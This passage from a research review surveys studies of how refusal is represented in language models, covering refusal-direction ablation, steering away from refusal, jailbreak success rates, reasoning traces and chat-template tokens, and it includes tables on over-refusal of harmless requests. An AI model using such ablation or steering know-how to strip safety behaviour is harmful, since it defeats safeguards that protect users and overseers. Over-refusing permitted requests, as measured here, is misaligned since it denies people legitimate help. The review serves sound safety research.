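An invented example shows why concentration could matter. Suppose three harmful prompts have identical residuals. Their average points the same way as each of them, so ablating that direction removes all three. Now suppose the residuals are equally long and perpendicular: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their average points along (1, 1, 1). Ablating that direction removes a third of each residual's squared length, which leaves about 82 percent of its length. With 16 equally long, perpendicular residuals, about 97 percent would remain.

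However, the part of a residual that remains after ablating the average direction may have nothing to do with refusal. Suppose 80 residuals each consist of a common part of length 1 and an equally long part that reflects the prompt's topic and is perpendicular to the common part and to the other topic parts. Their stable rank is 160/81, or about 2. If refusal depends only on the common part, ablating the average direction removes that part exactly, and the model stops refusing. A higher stable rank therefore weakens ablation only if the additional directions help to produce refusal. Labunets similarly notes that stable rank does not measure how strongly a direction causes refusal.

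### Passing variety back through the layers

The formula for g describes the last layer, but the refusal directions that work best in OLMo-2 1B come from layers 7 to 10 of 16. Opening words can affect those directions only if the variety in the gradients remains after backpropagation from the last layer to these earlier ones.

Labunets proves a bound for an idealized case in which the gradients for all the examples pass backward through a layer by the same invertible linear map. The stable rank of the gradients can grow or shrink by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the map's condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that it stretches any direction. A layer that stretches all directions about equally therefore roughly preserves the variety of the gradients.

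Neither assumption holds well in a real model. Attention depends on the prompt, so different prompts have different maps. The bound also weakens quickly over several layers. Even if κ were only 2, each layer could change the stable rank by a factor of 4, and eight layers by a factor of more than 65,000. Labunets acknowledges that the bound can become uninformative, so the measurements matter more than the theorem.

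In the first set of measurements, the stable rank of the gradients at layer 7 was on average 2.27 times that at layer 15, the last layer. The ratio ranged from 1.93 to 2.47 across nine settings with different numbers of openings. Because it was fairly steady, settings with a higher stable rank at the last layer also tended to have a higher one at layer 7. The ratio was about two even with a single opening, so it is not an effect of varied openings.

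A single shared map only partly explained this relation. Labunets fitted one using the 20 strongest directions at the last layer. These directions contained 99.8 percent of the squared length of the gradients there. Even on the examples used to fit it, the map reconstructed the layer-7 gradients with a relative error of 0.59 and misestimated the change in stable rank by 34 percent.

In a second set of measurements, the stable rank of the gradients again roughly doubled between layers 15 and 7, with an average factor of 2.16. The activation updates instead lost a little variety, with an average factor of 0.83. The updates better reflect what training does, so the factor of 2.27 probably overstates how much variety reaches the layers where refusal directions work best.

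### Do training updates match the refusal direction?

The first experiment tested whether the activation updates resemble the refusal residuals of the finished OLMo-2 1B chat model. Labunets used 60 prompts from each of seven datasets and computed the updates for three kinds of training reply: the model's normal refusals, its replies after ablation, and pseudorandom English tokens. The second and third kinds are controls to check whether any training step, not just training on refusals, moves activations along the refusal direction.

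The average updates passed this test. At layer 7, steps on refusals moved activations along the refusal direction, and steps on either kind of control moved them the opposite way. The effect was less consistent at layer 15. For refusals, the updates and the residuals had similar stable ranks, between about 1 and 3. The maximum possible with 60 prompts was 60, so both were highly concentrated.

The agreement was only partial in other respects. At layer 7, the main direction of the updates had an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction. This is far higher than for two random directions in 2,048 dimensions, but the refusal direction still accounts for only about 31 percent of the main direction's squared length. Labunets also compared the directions of variation that remained after subtracting the averages. At layer 15, the updates for refusals overlapped with the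 residuals more than the controls did in every dataset. At layer 7, the overlap was lower and depended more on the dataset than on the kind of reply.

The match also has a simpler explanation, because the model in this experiment had already learned to refuse. If it already uses a particular direction to make "I" likely after a harmful prompt, a step that makes "I" more likely will tend to move activations along that direction, whatever originally created it. The controls do not rule this out, since a step toward some other first token would tend to move activations the opposite way. The experiment shows that first-token training acts on the refusal direction in a finished model, but it is weaker evidence that such training produced the direction. A better test would measure the updates while a base model is first learning to refuse.

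### Varying the openings without training

Two more tests also left the model's weights unchanged. In the first, Labunets took 80 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak that the model normally refuses with a reply starting with "I". He paired each prompt with a short refusal drawn at random from a pool with 1, 2, 4 or up to 16 different first tokens. Since the prompts stayed the same, any change in the gradients had to come from the refusals.

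The stable rank of the gradients rose with the number of openings at every layer from 7 to 15. At the last layer it soon leveled off because the model's predictions p were the same in every setting, the same effect as the shared push away from "Sure" in the earlier illustration. The test supports the first steps of the argument quite well, but it involves only gradients. The model was not trained on the new refusals, so there was no change in its refusal behavior to measure.

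The second test did measure ablation, but in a less controlled way. It used nine sets of 80 prompts that the model refuses, chosen so that the refusals paired with each set in WildJailbreak had between 1 and 16 different first tokens. In sets with more first tokens, the refusal residuals had a higher stable rank, and ablation increased the harmfulness of the replies less. It also reduced refusals slightly less.

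In this test, the number of openings changed because the prompts changed. Sets with more varied openings may also have covered more varied topics, which could itself spread out the residuals. The model's own refusals also began in far fewer ways than the ones in the dataset. The test suggests that ablating one direction works less well when the residuals are more spread out, but it can't show that training on varied openings spreads them out.

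### Fine-tuning on varied refusals

The third test came closest to the question by training the model. Labunets took 40 harmless chemistry prompts, which the chat model did not refuse at first, and fine-tuned separate copies to refuse them. The prompts were the same for every copy, but the refusals started with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens, used as equally often as possible. By the lemma, the stable ranks of the five target matrices were 1, 4, 8, 10 and 13.3. (With 16 openings and 40 prompts, some openings have to occur three times, and 40/3 is 13.3.)

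Because the copies learned at different speeds, Labunets compared them at the first checkpoint where each one refused at least 60 percent of the prompts, then ablated its difference-in-means direction from layer 8. Copies trained with more openings had refusal residuals with a higher stable rank, most clearly in the middle and late layers, and ablation reduced their refusals less.

For two of the copies, Labunets also measured the effect of ablation throughout training. Ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 0.55 in the copy with 8 openings and 0.375 in the copy with 16. If these rates cover all 40 prompts, the drops correspond to 22 and 15 prompts, a difference of 7. In both copies, the effect peaked briefly during training and then declined. The measured effect therefore depends heavily on the checkpoint, and a small difference in timing could make one copy look more resistant to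 ablation than another.

This is the best evidence in the study that varied openings make refusal harder to ablate, because the prompts were identical and the refusal rates were roughly matched. But the copies were trained for different numbers of steps, and they started from a model that already refused harmful requests, usually in its own stock wording. A copy that learned familiar openings might have reused the existing refusal direction, while one that learned unfamiliar openings might have needed to develop something new. Training another copy on one unusual opening, repeated 40 times, would help separate the effect of variety from that of unfamiliarity.

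Even if the result is right, the spread is modest. The refusal residuals had stable ranks of about 1 to 3 across the datasets in the earlier comparison, and a rise within or somewhat above that range would still leave refusal localized to a few directions. Labunets ablated only one direction at a time, so the experiments don't show whether refusal would survive ablating several at once. This is a serious gap because *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* reports families of refusal directions. Labunets concludes that varied refusals are unlikely to be a complete defense on their own.

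### What the released checkpoints add

OLMo's developers published the model at several stages of training, so Labunets could look for the stage at which an effective refusal direction appears. Labunets compared five versions on 60 harmful prompts: the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning, the version after preference optimization, the version after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and the final chat model.

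The base model rarely refused, and ablation had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all the prompts, and ablation reduced its refusals. This timing fits the proposed explanation, because supervised fine-tuning is the stage that trains the model directly on the first tokens of refusals. It doesn't prove the explanation, since that stage changed many other things. The weak effect in the base model also doesn't show that the model has no direction related to harm or refusal, because there were few refusals for ablation to remove.

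The derivation covers only supervised training, so it makes no direct prediction about later stages. Ablation reduced refusals considerably more after preference optimization than after supervised fine-tuning alone, even though the refusal directions and the stable ranks of the residuals were very similar at the two stages. Something other than stable rank therefore changed how well ablation worked in this comparison. The refusal direction grew longer after supervised fine-tuning, which may be part of the reason.

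*Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to treat rank as a general measure of robustness. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model against a changing set of jailbreaks. At first the jailbreaks never succeeded, mainly because the model refused almost everything, but by the end of training a fixed set of them succeeded 25 percent of the time. The same set succeeded 58 percent of the time against a comparison model with ordinary fine-tuning. A measure related to stable rank stayed between about 1.23 and 1.27 in both models throughout training, but the layer at which the most useful refusal direction appeared changed.

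These results do not contradict the fine-tuning experiment on OLMo, because Lan and colleagues measured resistance to jailbreak prompts rather than to ablation, and calculated rank from average directions at different layers and positions rather than from individual prompts. The results still show that refusal can become much more or less robust without spreading over more directions.

Labunets studied only one model, with about a billion parameters, and used only English prompts, with 40 to 80 in each test. Labunets also took the direction for each test from the same prompts used to test ablation, so ablation may be less effective on new prompts. Because the prompts were the same, the weaker effect with varied openings was not due to a direction failing to transfer to new prompts.

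### Could varied openings explain the extended-refusal result?

Repeated opening words could explain part of why refusal is concentrated, but this is an inference that neither Labunets nor Abu Shairah and colleagues tested directly. It fits both the control experiment on Qwen2.5 3B and the fine-tuning results on OLMo.

Varied first tokens may not be enough to make a model as resistant to ablation as the extended-refusal models. In the OLMo experiment, ablation still lowered the refusal rate by as much as 37.5 percentage points with 16 different openings, compared with at most 9 points for the extended-refusal models. This comparison is rough because the models, prompts and judges were different.

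Extended refusals may also have less varied first tokens than one might expect, because explanations of different topics can start with the same common word. Epifantsev and colleagues found that 31.2 percent of Llama-3.1 8B's non-refusing replies began with "The" and 28.2 percent with "To". If extended refusals started with tokens in similar proportions, their target matrix would have a stable rank of about 3.2, which is higher than for refusals that all start with "I" but far below 16. Counting the first tokens of the 4,289 training refusals would show how varied they are.

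Whether an opening reveals the refusal could also matter, regardless of how much openings vary. After a neutral opening, the model has to learn refusal mostly from later tokens, which the derivation leaves out. Using the same neutral opening in every response could then protect refusal from ablation just as well as varying the openings.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes an internal direction closely tied to an opening word. In Qwen3 1.7B, a probe detected when the model was about to decline a question for lack of knowledge. Those replies nearly always began with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the ten tokens that the probe's direction promoted most were all forms of "as". The case is only suggestive, because these were not safety refusals and the direction appeared late in the network. But if the directions that researchers ablate in safety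 experiments partly represent the first word of the reply, ablating them would have less effect on a model whose refusals start the same way as its other answers.

Existing chat models offer few natural examples for testing this. Only about 3 percent of refusals from the 16 models that Li and colleagues examined put a substantive explanation before the refusal itself. Their automated judge agreed only moderately with human labels on this feature, so the true share may differ somewhat, but the format is clearly unusual.

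## Training models to reason before they decide

Ordinary chat models seldom explain themselves before they refuse, but reasoning models work through almost every request in a chain of thought before replying to the user. Unlike the overview in an extended refusal, which stays neutral about whether to help, a chain of thought can address that question directly, so the refusal may depend on text the model has just written.

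### Why the order could matter

If the verdict comes first, the model has to reach it from the activations for the prompt. If reasoning comes first, the attention heads can also draw on the activations for every token of the reasoning, often hundreds of them. For a prompt x and a reasoning trace z, the probability of refusal is

p(refuse | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(refuse | x, z)

where the sum covers every trace the model might write. Suppose a model writes one of two traces, each half the time, and always refuses after one and never after the other. Given only the prompt, the outcome is a coin toss, but once the trace is fixed it is certain. If the model instead refused half the time after either trace, the choice of trace would make no difference.

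Outcomes alone can't always show whether a model decided before or during its reasoning. If a model always refuses a request and always writes similar reasoning first, it might have decided at the end of the prompt and written a trace to match, or it might have worked out the decision in the trace and reached the same answer each time.

Research on classification shows that the order of the training text can change what a model learns even if the content stays the same. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) found that models performed worse when trained to explain a prediction before making it, and that performance recovered when the same explanations came after the prediction. The proposed reason is that the training explanations came from a generator that had been given the correct answer. At run time the model has to write its own explanation without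 the answer, so its prediction depends on text that may be wrong.

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of classifying unsafe prompts, describes the best placement of the label as unsettled, although several results it cites favor putting the label first. It also describes an experiment that put meaningless filler tokens before the label. The filler helped somewhat, but never as much as a real explanation, so the explanation's benefit came partly from its content. These results concern accuracy and don't show where a model represents its decision.

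### Three ways to train a refusal

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared the internal effects of training with and without reasoning. They trained Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen3 8B with each of three methods:

- Plain supervised fine-tuning, on a target reply for each prompt.
- Reasoning fine-tuning, which adds an explanation of why the request is safe or harmful before the reply.
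- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which uses a preferred and a rejected reply for each prompt, without reasoning.

ORPO adds a term to the ordinary loss that rewards the model for favoring the preferred reply:

loss = −log p(preferred) − β log σ(log [odds(preferred) / odds(rejected)])

Here odds(y) = p(y) / (1 − p(y)), p is a probability adjusted for the reply's length, and β was 0.1.

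The researchers describe the training data as fixed across the methods, but only the two kinds of fine-tuning match closely. Both used 16,000 ordinary prompts from the Alpaca collection and 4,000 from BeaverTails, a safety collection. ORPO used 11,179 pairs, apparently all from BeaverTails, so its share of safety examples was much larger. With the reported batch size of 128 and three passes through the data, ORPO made about 260 weight updates and the other methods about 470. Any difference between ORPO and the others could therefore come from the data.

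Comparing plain and reasoning fine-tuning is fairer, but the two differ in more than order. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning, which adds content to the target replies and makes them longer. Qwen3 8B was already a reasoning model, and the researchers turned on its thinking mode only for the reasoning version.

The methods produced quite different behavior. The table's two jailbreak columns show the share of harmful requests that succeeded, and the last column shows the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

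| Model and training | WildJailbreak success (%) | StrongREJECT success (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| Llama, plain | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama, reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama, ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma, before training | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| Gemma, plain | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemma, reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
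| Gemma, ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen, before training | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
| Qwen, plain | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen, reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen, ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

Compared with plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning with reasoning reduced unnecessary refusals in all three models. It also reduced attack success on StrongREJECT, but made little difference on WildJailbreak except in Gemma. The versions therefore differ in which requests they refuse, which alone could cause some differences in their activations.

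### The refusal directions

Nguyen and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction at every layer from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Activations tend to grow as they pass through a network, so the researchers divided each direction's length by the average length of the activations at that layer. They call the result the direction's normalized magnitude, which is roughly its strength.

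In all three models, the directions from plain fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from reasoning fine-tuning. In Gemma, all three directions became more similar in layers 13 to 21 and then separated again, though the cosine similarity between plain fine-tuning and ORPO fell only from 0.8 to 0.72. In Qwen, only the plain fine-tuning and ORPO directions converged in the middle layers. In Llama, the directions converged little.

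With plain fine-tuning and ORPO, the strength of the direction peaked in layers 22 to 27 in Llama and 22 to 30 in Qwen, then declined. With reasoning, it rose gradually through both networks without a sharp peak. The exception was Gemma, where the direction in the reasoning version was strongest in two groups of layers, 24 to 26 and 36 to 37.

This is evidence that reasoning fine-tuning spreads the refusal direction's strength over more layers in two of the three models. Because the method finds exactly one direction per layer, the result doesn't show that refusal uses more directions.

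The directions may also differ simply because the models are about to write different words. The directions are computed from activations on the prompts. After a harmful prompt, a model with plain fine-tuning is about to refuse, while one trained to reason may be about to start by explaining why the question is harmful.

Llama provides some evidence against this. In the researchers' examples, the reasoning-trained Llama sometimes refused at once without reasoning, especially on direct harmful requests from the collection they used to compute the directions. Yet its direction differed from those of the other two versions. Training on reasoning may therefore change how a model represents refusal even when the model doesn't reason at run time. A count of how often Llama skipped its reasoning would strengthen this argument.

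### The components

The researchers then used activation patching to find the components that mattered. They ran a model on a harmful prompt, replaced one part's output with its output on a harmless prompt, and calculated

effect = (L_patched − L_harmful) / (L_harmless − L_harmful)

where L is the score of the most likely refusal token minus the score of the most likely compliance token. An effect of 1 means that the replacement moved this difference all the way to its value on the harmless prompt, so the part had been supporting refusal. A negative effect means that the part had been holding refusal back. The researchers tested whole layers first, and then tested MLPs and selected attention heads in the five layers with the largest effects.

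In the reasoning-trained Llama, replacing the output of the layer 31 MLP alone almost eliminated the model's preference for a refusal token (an effect of +0.90). After plain fine-tuning, the most important component was an attention head in layer 30 that suppressed refusal, with an effect of −0.33. After ORPO, the effects were spread over several MLPs.

The effects of Gemma's components were also more uneven with reasoning than without it. After plain fine-tuning and ORPO, every component tested had an effect between +0.24 and +0.47. After reasoning fine-tuning, one MLP had an effect of −0.44 and another +0.25, while all the heads had effects between −0.09 and +0.08. In Qwen, MLPs mattered most under all three methods.

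When the researchers resampled the prompts and ranked the components again, the ranking for the reasoning-trained Gemma barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.93. The correlations for plain fine-tuning and ORPO were only 0.45 and 0.39. These results are consistent with a few components standing out in the reasoning version and many contributing about equally in the others.

So whether reasoning training makes refusal more distributed depends on the measure:

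| Measure after reasoning fine-tuning | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the direction across layers | More gradual than with the other methods | Strongest in two groups of layers | More gradual than with the other methods |
| Effects of components | One MLP dominates | Less uniform than with the other methods | MLPs dominate, as with the other methods |

The two results for Llama are compatible, because a direction can build up over many layers even if a single MLP strongly influences the final choice of word. Layer 31 is the last of Llama's 32 layers (counting from zero), so its MLP writes just before the model chooses a token. All the individual components above are in the last fifth of their networks. Arditi and colleagues excluded candidate directions from that part of the network because directions there can do little more than favor a particular next token. The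 +0.90 may therefore reflect how Llama puts a refusal into words more than where it decides to refuse.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found a clearer contrast between measures in OLMo-3 7B, a chat model that does not write out its reasoning. Refusal was distributed over many components but localized to one direction. The head that contributed most to the refusal direction accounted for only 11.7 percent of the total across heads, and it took 67 heads to reach 80 percent. Yet ablating one direction in the model's weights lowered its refusal rate from 0.575 to zero.

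### A three-way trade-off

Nguyen and colleagues argue that safety training should produce a model with three properties:

- Refusal is spread out, without too much of it in any one type of component.
- Capability is preserved when steering makes the model refuse more.
- Targeted correction is possible, so that small, local changes can fix the model's safety behavior.

They report that no method they tried achieved all three, and call this an alignment trilemma. Much of the evidence comes from steering toward refusal. In the reasoning-trained Gemma, steering at layers 22 to 26 lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 36.0 to 17.2 percent, while accuracy on 200 MMLU questions from five subjects stayed near 43 percent.

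The same kind of steering cut Llama's accuracy from 31.5 to 4.0 percent in the reasoning version and to zero in the other two versions. In Qwen with plain fine-tuning, steering cut jailbreak success from 32.8 to 5.6 percent but also cut accuracy from 59 to 30 percent. Steering a single attention head gave little benefit in Gemma and made Llama repeat one token.

Refusal that is spread across many components may be hard to correct with a targeted change, because changing one component leaves others that do the same job. But a targeted change may still work when many heads write along one direction, as in OLMo-3, because a change along that direction can affect their combined output.

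The researchers observed the trilemma with three methods on three models, but did not prove that the three properties are incompatible. Some of the failures they report also don't fit their definitions. They count longer outputs against reasoning fine-tuning, although output length is not one of the three properties. They count unnecessary refusals against ORPO as a failure to preserve capability, but by their definition the ORPO-trained Gemma did fairly well, since its MMLU accuracy stayed around 45 percent under steering.

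The single-head test in Llama also had a technical problem. The intervention made the model repeat the question even with the steering strength set to zero, when the model should have behaved normally. The steering results come from single evaluation runs, and the researchers did not test reasoning combined with preference training.

### Steering with the reasoning fixed, absent or regenerated

Training on reasoning and reasoning at run time are separate things, as the Llama examples illustrate. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied the second by keeping the model the same and changing its chain of thought. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on reasoning traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. It normally refused all 100 harmful requests in their test. They then steered it away from refusal along a difference-in-means direction:

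| Steering while answering | Chain of thought | Requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0 |
| Yes | Original, held fixed | 39 to 43 |
| Yes | None | 70 |
| Yes | Regenerated under steering | 94 |
| No | Regenerated under steering | 48 |

With the original reasoning in place, steering failed in more than half the cases. Reasoning written under steering changed 48 percent of the outcomes even after the steering had stopped (last row), so the reasoning itself affects the outcome.

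Yang and colleagues conclude that the activations and the chain of thought jointly represent refusal. But written text affects later tokens only through the activations at its own positions, so the result is best described as refusal distributed over token positions. It is not good evidence that refusal uses more directions, because intervening on a single direction while the model wrote its reasoning reversed 94 percent of refusals.

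The 70 percent figure is harder to interpret because the experiment never removed the reasoning without also steering the model. Removing the reasoning alone might have made the model less likely to refuse. The researchers also tested only one model and did not establish which parts of the reasoning caused the change.

### GPT-OSS-20B

GPT-OSS-20B learned to reason about safety policies before answering, through fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Studies disagree on whether ablating a single direction removes its refusals. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ablating directions from the end of the prompt, the last token of the reasoning, and the average over the reasoning failed to remove its refusals while keeping its output coherent.

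Those failures could be because the model can re-establish its refusal at many positions or because refusal is spread over several directions, and the test can't distinguish between the two. GPT-OSS-20B also differs from the chat models in architecture and training data, so the result can't isolate the effect of learning to reason first.

The evidence that the model's reasoning affects its decision is better. When the researcher supplied reasoning that argued a harmless request was harmful, the model refused in all 7 cases. Reasoning that argued a request was harmless reversed 6 of 10 refusals, and 5 of 10 in a repeat test. The activations also moved along the refusal direction, but they moved at least as far along about one in five random directions. This small experiment therefore shows that the reasoning affects behavior, but not that it does so through the refusal direction.

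### Does the reasoning carry the decision or follow it?

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested whether the chain of thought affects compliance, using only reasoning that the models wrote themselves. For each of 1,946 prompts, the researchers generated five chains of thought and then five replies from each chain. In all four models, compliance varied much less among replies from the same chain than among replies from different chains. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1. So the outcome was not always settled before the reasoning started.

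The researchers then looked at prompts for which different reasoning chains led to opposite outcomes. In the distilled Llama model, the first few sentences usually determined the outcome, and often the first sentence alone did. Of two openings with nearly the same meaning, one could consistently lead to refusal and the other to compliance. The same openings had broadly similar effects in a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher, so both models may have inherited associations between particular openings and refusal. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became settled more gradually. These prompts are not typical, since the researchers chose them because the reasoning affected the outcome.

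In probing studies, the decision appears to come earlier. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained probes on the activation at the first token of the reasoning in four models, including GPT-OSS-20B. The probes predicted whether the model would refuse with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the first word did little better than chance. Probes on the prompt were weak until its last few positions, where their accuracy rose sharply.

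The later reasoning usually changed little. Ri and colleagues cut off each trace at various points, generated eight replies from each partial trace, and calculated

variation = 4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of replies that refused. This is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. After only 20 percent of the trace, the average was already below 0.2. Between 15 and 34 percent of traces switched at some point between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance, but 71 to 92 percent of those switches had no significant effect on the outcome.

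These findings conflict less with the resampling results than they appear to. If the first sentence determines the outcome, little variation in outcome will remain after 20 percent of the trace. And since the probes used one trace per prompt, they could do well by detecting which prompts the model usually refuses. The reasoning could therefore still determine the outcome for a minority of prompts. A stronger test would train probes to predict different outcomes for the same prompt.

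*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found a similar early signal for the decision whether to use an external tool. In Qwen3 4B and GLM-Z1 9B, probes predicted the choice with an AUROC above 0.9 before any reasoning. At the strongest setting, steering along the corresponding direction reversed 11 to 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and test, while steering along an unrelated direction reversed none. The reasoning often justified the new choice. Under steering, one model that had no tool for playing a song decided to set the volume instead.

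Esakkiraja and colleagues took the direction from activations before the reasoning, but they also applied it while the model was reasoning. Their experiment shows that the direction affects the choice, but not that the model had chosen before it started reasoning. Steering also worked better on Qwen3 4B with reasoning than without it (62 against 29 percent in one test). As in the experiment on refusal by Yang and colleagues, the reasoning that the model writes under steering may strengthen the effect of the steering.

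Probes cannot always detect a model's decision early in its reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that choose whether to act or abstain. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, probes still did no better than a classifier that used only text, with an AUROC of at most 0.68. The probes' AUROC rose to 0.976 at the end of the reasoning, but by then they may just be detecting an explanation that the model has already written.

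Probes can also pick up upcoming words rather than a decision. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) notes that just before a model writes a possible answer, its activation has to contain the information needed to write it, whether or not the model has settled on that answer. A refusal probe applied early in the reasoning is usually far from the final verdict, but it might detect that the next sentence will call the request harmful. Even a strong refusal signal during the reasoning doesn't guarantee a refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* found that in several poorly aligned models, the signal stayed high through most of the reasoning and dropped sharply at the closing tokens.

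Ri and colleagues also found that methods that trained models on reasoning from other sources lowered the AUROC at the first token by 0.11 on average, while methods that used the model's own reasoning left it about the same. This suggests that the reasoning in the training data can affect how early a decision becomes readable. But all of these methods put reasoning before the verdict, and they differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. The drop in AUROC also didn't come with more switches that affected the outcome. The decision may have moved later in the trace, or it may only have become harder for a linear probe to read.

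## Chat templates, marker tokens and forced answer formats

The last few tokens that an ordinary chat model reads before it replies are always the same, unlike a chain of thought, which is new text each time. They belong to the chat template, the fixed text that developers put around each message to mark who is speaking. In Llama-3 8B, five template tokens separate the user's message from the reply: a marker that ends the user's turn, a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a double line break.

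The template tokens after the user's message are a convenient place for a model to combine information into a decision. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so these tokens can draw on the whole message, while template text before the message can't hold any information about it. They also have little content of their own to represent, and the loss on the first token of the reply is applied at the last of them.

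Researchers usually look for refusal directions at the chat template's tokens. *COSMIC* (2025), a method for choosing refusal directions, takes one candidate from every layer at each of five template positions. Activations there are expected to reflect the prompt's subject less, and the model's preparation to reply more, than activations elsewhere. This is sensible, but finding a strong direction at the template doesn't show that other positions lack one.

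### Do safety decisions rely on the template?

Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, tested whether models judge requests mainly from the template tokens or from the user's message. They studied six chat models: Gemma-2 2B and 9B, Llama-2 7B, Llama-3.2 3B, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same number of tokens, so that the token positions lined up.

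Their first test measured attention. Each head divides a total weight of 1 among the positions it reads. For every head, the researchers added up the weight that the last position gave to each region and calculated

shift = average weight on harmful requests − average weight on harmless requests

Across the models, more attention heads shifted strongly toward the template than away from it on harmful requests, and more shifted strongly away from the user's message than toward it. In Llama-3 8B, the average attention weight fell by 0.05 on the message and rose by 0.045 on the template.

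Llama-2 fits this account less well. Attention to the message fell by 0.178, but attention to the template rose by only 0.025, while attention to the first token of the input rose by 0.150. Heads often attend to that token when they are contributing little or nothing to the output, so much of the change in Llama-2 may come from heads becoming inactive.

Attention weights show which positions a head reads from, but not whether the information there matters. The second test therefore used activation patching. When a head reads from a position, it copies a vector, called a value, computed from the activation there. The researchers ran each model on a harmful request but swapped in the values from the matching harmless request, either at the message or at the template. They then measured how far the activation at the last template token moved toward compliance. They left the values at that last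 token unchanged, because changing them would have affected the measurement directly.

Swapping the template values in a small number of heads had a large effect, while swapping the message values had little. In most of the models, a clear gap between the two effects remained even as the researchers included more heads. This is good evidence that the last position gets its information about harmfulness mainly from the other template tokens. The message still matters because those tokens got their information from it, and they kept the information from the harmful request when the researchers swapped the message values.

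The template also carries information that has nothing to do with safety. In one case, Leong and colleagues kept the swapped template values in place while Llama-3 8B wrote a whole reply. The reply opened with "A simple math problem!" before turning to the actual request, probably because content from the harmless prompt had carried over. They didn't run the same tests on a behavior unrelated to safety, such as choosing which language to reply in, so chat models may prepare any reply by gathering information at the template.

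They also had no model trained without a template for comparison, so they could not show that training with a template causes this reliance. A small case study suggests that a template may not be necessary. When a harmful and a harmless prompt both ended in a quotation mark, the activations at that mark had a considerable effect on refusal in Gemma-2 2B, much as activations at the template did. Perhaps models gather information at whatever uninformative token follows the content.

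*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) offers some evidence that template tokens are special. The researchers inserted tokens from the assistant header into the middle of replies and found that activations at those tokens separated harmful from harmless text more clearly than the activation at the last word of the reply. Even a single "assistant" token worked far better than a line break, which suggests that uninformative tokens are not all equally useful. Training with the template probably gives its tokens a special role, but measuring the size of this effect would require a comparison with differently trained models.

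### Moving the safety check into the reply

Relying on a few positions could make refusal fragile. In Llama-3 8B, successful jailbreaks weakened the signal of harmfulness at every template position. When a jailbreak failed, the signal at the last template positions started low but recovered in the middle layers.

Leong and colleagues then tried to detach the safety check from the template in two of the models. They took a difference-in-means direction from one template position and used it as a probe on every token of the reply. Whenever the probe detected harmful content, they added the direction to the activation to trigger a refusal. This lowered the success rate of all the jailbreaks that had worked before:

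| Model | Type of jailbreak | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | Handwritten prompt | 89.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B | Generated suffix | 62.3 | 5.7 |
| Gemma-2 9B | Request refined by another model | 94.3 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3 8B | Handwritten prompt | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | Generated suffix | 29.6 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | Request refined by another model | 56.6 | 16.2 |

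These results may somewhat overstate the method's effectiveness. The researchers chose the probe using harmful replies obtained with the second and third types of jailbreak, which gave it an advantage against those types. They also didn't report how often the method made the models refuse harmless requests. As they acknowledge, the method leaves the model's weights unchanged, so any reliance on the template that the model learned remains.

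The probe's success outside the template is more relevant to localization. In Llama-3 8B, a direction from the last template token also separated harmful from harmless replies fairly accurately across their first 50 tokens. The model may rely on a few positions when it first decides, but the direction it uses there still distinguishes harmful from harmless content at many others.

### The first few tokens of the reply

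Work on safety training had already found a similar concentration just after the template. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, argued that safety training mostly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of its reply. This pattern is known as shallow alignment. One way to measure it is to compare the safety-trained model with its base version at each position t of a reply:

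Dₜ = Σᵥ p_trained(v) · log [p_trained(v) / p_base(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and both models receive the same prompt and the same reply up to that point. Dₜ is zero when their predictions are identical and grows as they diverge.

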